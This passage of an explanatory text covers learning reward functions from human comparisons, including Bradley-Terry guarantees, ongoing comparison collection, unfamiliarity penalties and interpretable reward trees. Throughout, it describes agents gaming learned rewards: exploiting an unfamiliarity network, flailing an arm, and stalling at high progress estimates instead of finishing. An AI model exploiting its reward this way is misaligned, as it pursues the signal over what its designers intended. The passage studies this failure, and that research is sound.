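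They prove that this leads to a nearly optimal policy, and that halving the permitted shortfall takes about four times as many answers. The guarantee requires known features and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Its bound on the number of answers also grows exponentially with the largest total reward a run can earn, because raters almost always pick the better of two very unequal runs, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is. Variety along the listed features would not have prevented the feeding robot's failure if the list had contained only signed position, because a weighted sum of signed positions cannot peak at the mouth.

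Researchers who rely on comparisons alone collect new ones during training, which catches mistakes like the endless rallies in *Pong*. Tien and colleagues tried this too, starting with a trained reward. They sampled ten runs from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and updated both the reward and the agent. They repeated this 50 times, but the agents still performed poorly. The test was preliminary, and it started from a reward that was already wrong, whereas the 2017 method collects comparisons from the beginning. But together with McKinney and colleagues' results, it suggests that new comparisons mainly protect the agent being trained at the time. A reward that others will reuse also needs comparisons of bad and mediocre behaviour.

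Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for behaviour unlike that in the data, as Ziegler and colleagues did successfully with language models. They used a separate network to estimate how unfamiliar the behaviour was. The agent learned to exploit that network as well, and the results got worse.

Another approach is to accept that the reward may be wrong and make it readable. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neural network with a tree of yes-or-no rules, such as whether an aircraft is below an altitude of 50. Each path through the rules ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. The program first gives each run a score, choosing the scores to fit the comparisons. A leaf's reward is an average of these scores, weighted toward runs that spend more time there. The program keeps adding whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted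 comparisons, then prunes rules that contribute little. It also makes all the scores have the same sign, which is another way of choosing the constant.

Agents learned three simulated flying tasks using rewards that either trees or neural networks had fitted to 1,000 synthetic comparisons per task. Agents trained on the trees typically fell short of an agent with the true reward by 12%, 4% and 5% of the gap between that agent and a random one. With neural networks, the shortfall was at most about 1%. On two of the tasks the trees predicted the comparisons better than the networks did, yet the agents trained on them did worse, so here too accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour.

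In exchange, a person can check about 20 leaves. In the task of chasing another aircraft, one tree had correctly learned to penalise flying below 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance was 20, since none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. It also used features that the true reward ignored, and one leaf had a high reward because of a single moment in a single run. Bewley and colleagues could trace each of these results to the comparisons that produced it. A rule that rewarded any spoon position beyond the mouth would be just as easy to spot. But trees need inputs that mean something to the reader, so they suit designers who already have a good list of measurements and would be of little use with raw camera images.

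General knowledge about movement prevents other mistakes. In the scratching task, part of the learned reward depended directly on the commands to two of the arm's joints, which made the arm flail. A network that had learned to predict the results of actions, like Metcalf and colleagues', might have given similar rewards to different commands with the same result. But learning to predict results would not have taught it to penalize a spoon behind the head, because that position is predictable too.

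A reward model trained on many tasks has probably had enough examples of people eating to locate a mouth. It tends to make mistakes about details that rarely mattered in its training, such as which drawer the instruction named. The constant added to each step's reward also remains a problem. Suppose an agent receives a progress estimate between 0 and 1 as its reward at every step, and the run ends when it succeeds. Finishing at once earns at most 1 more point, while staying at 0.9 for another 50 steps earns 45.
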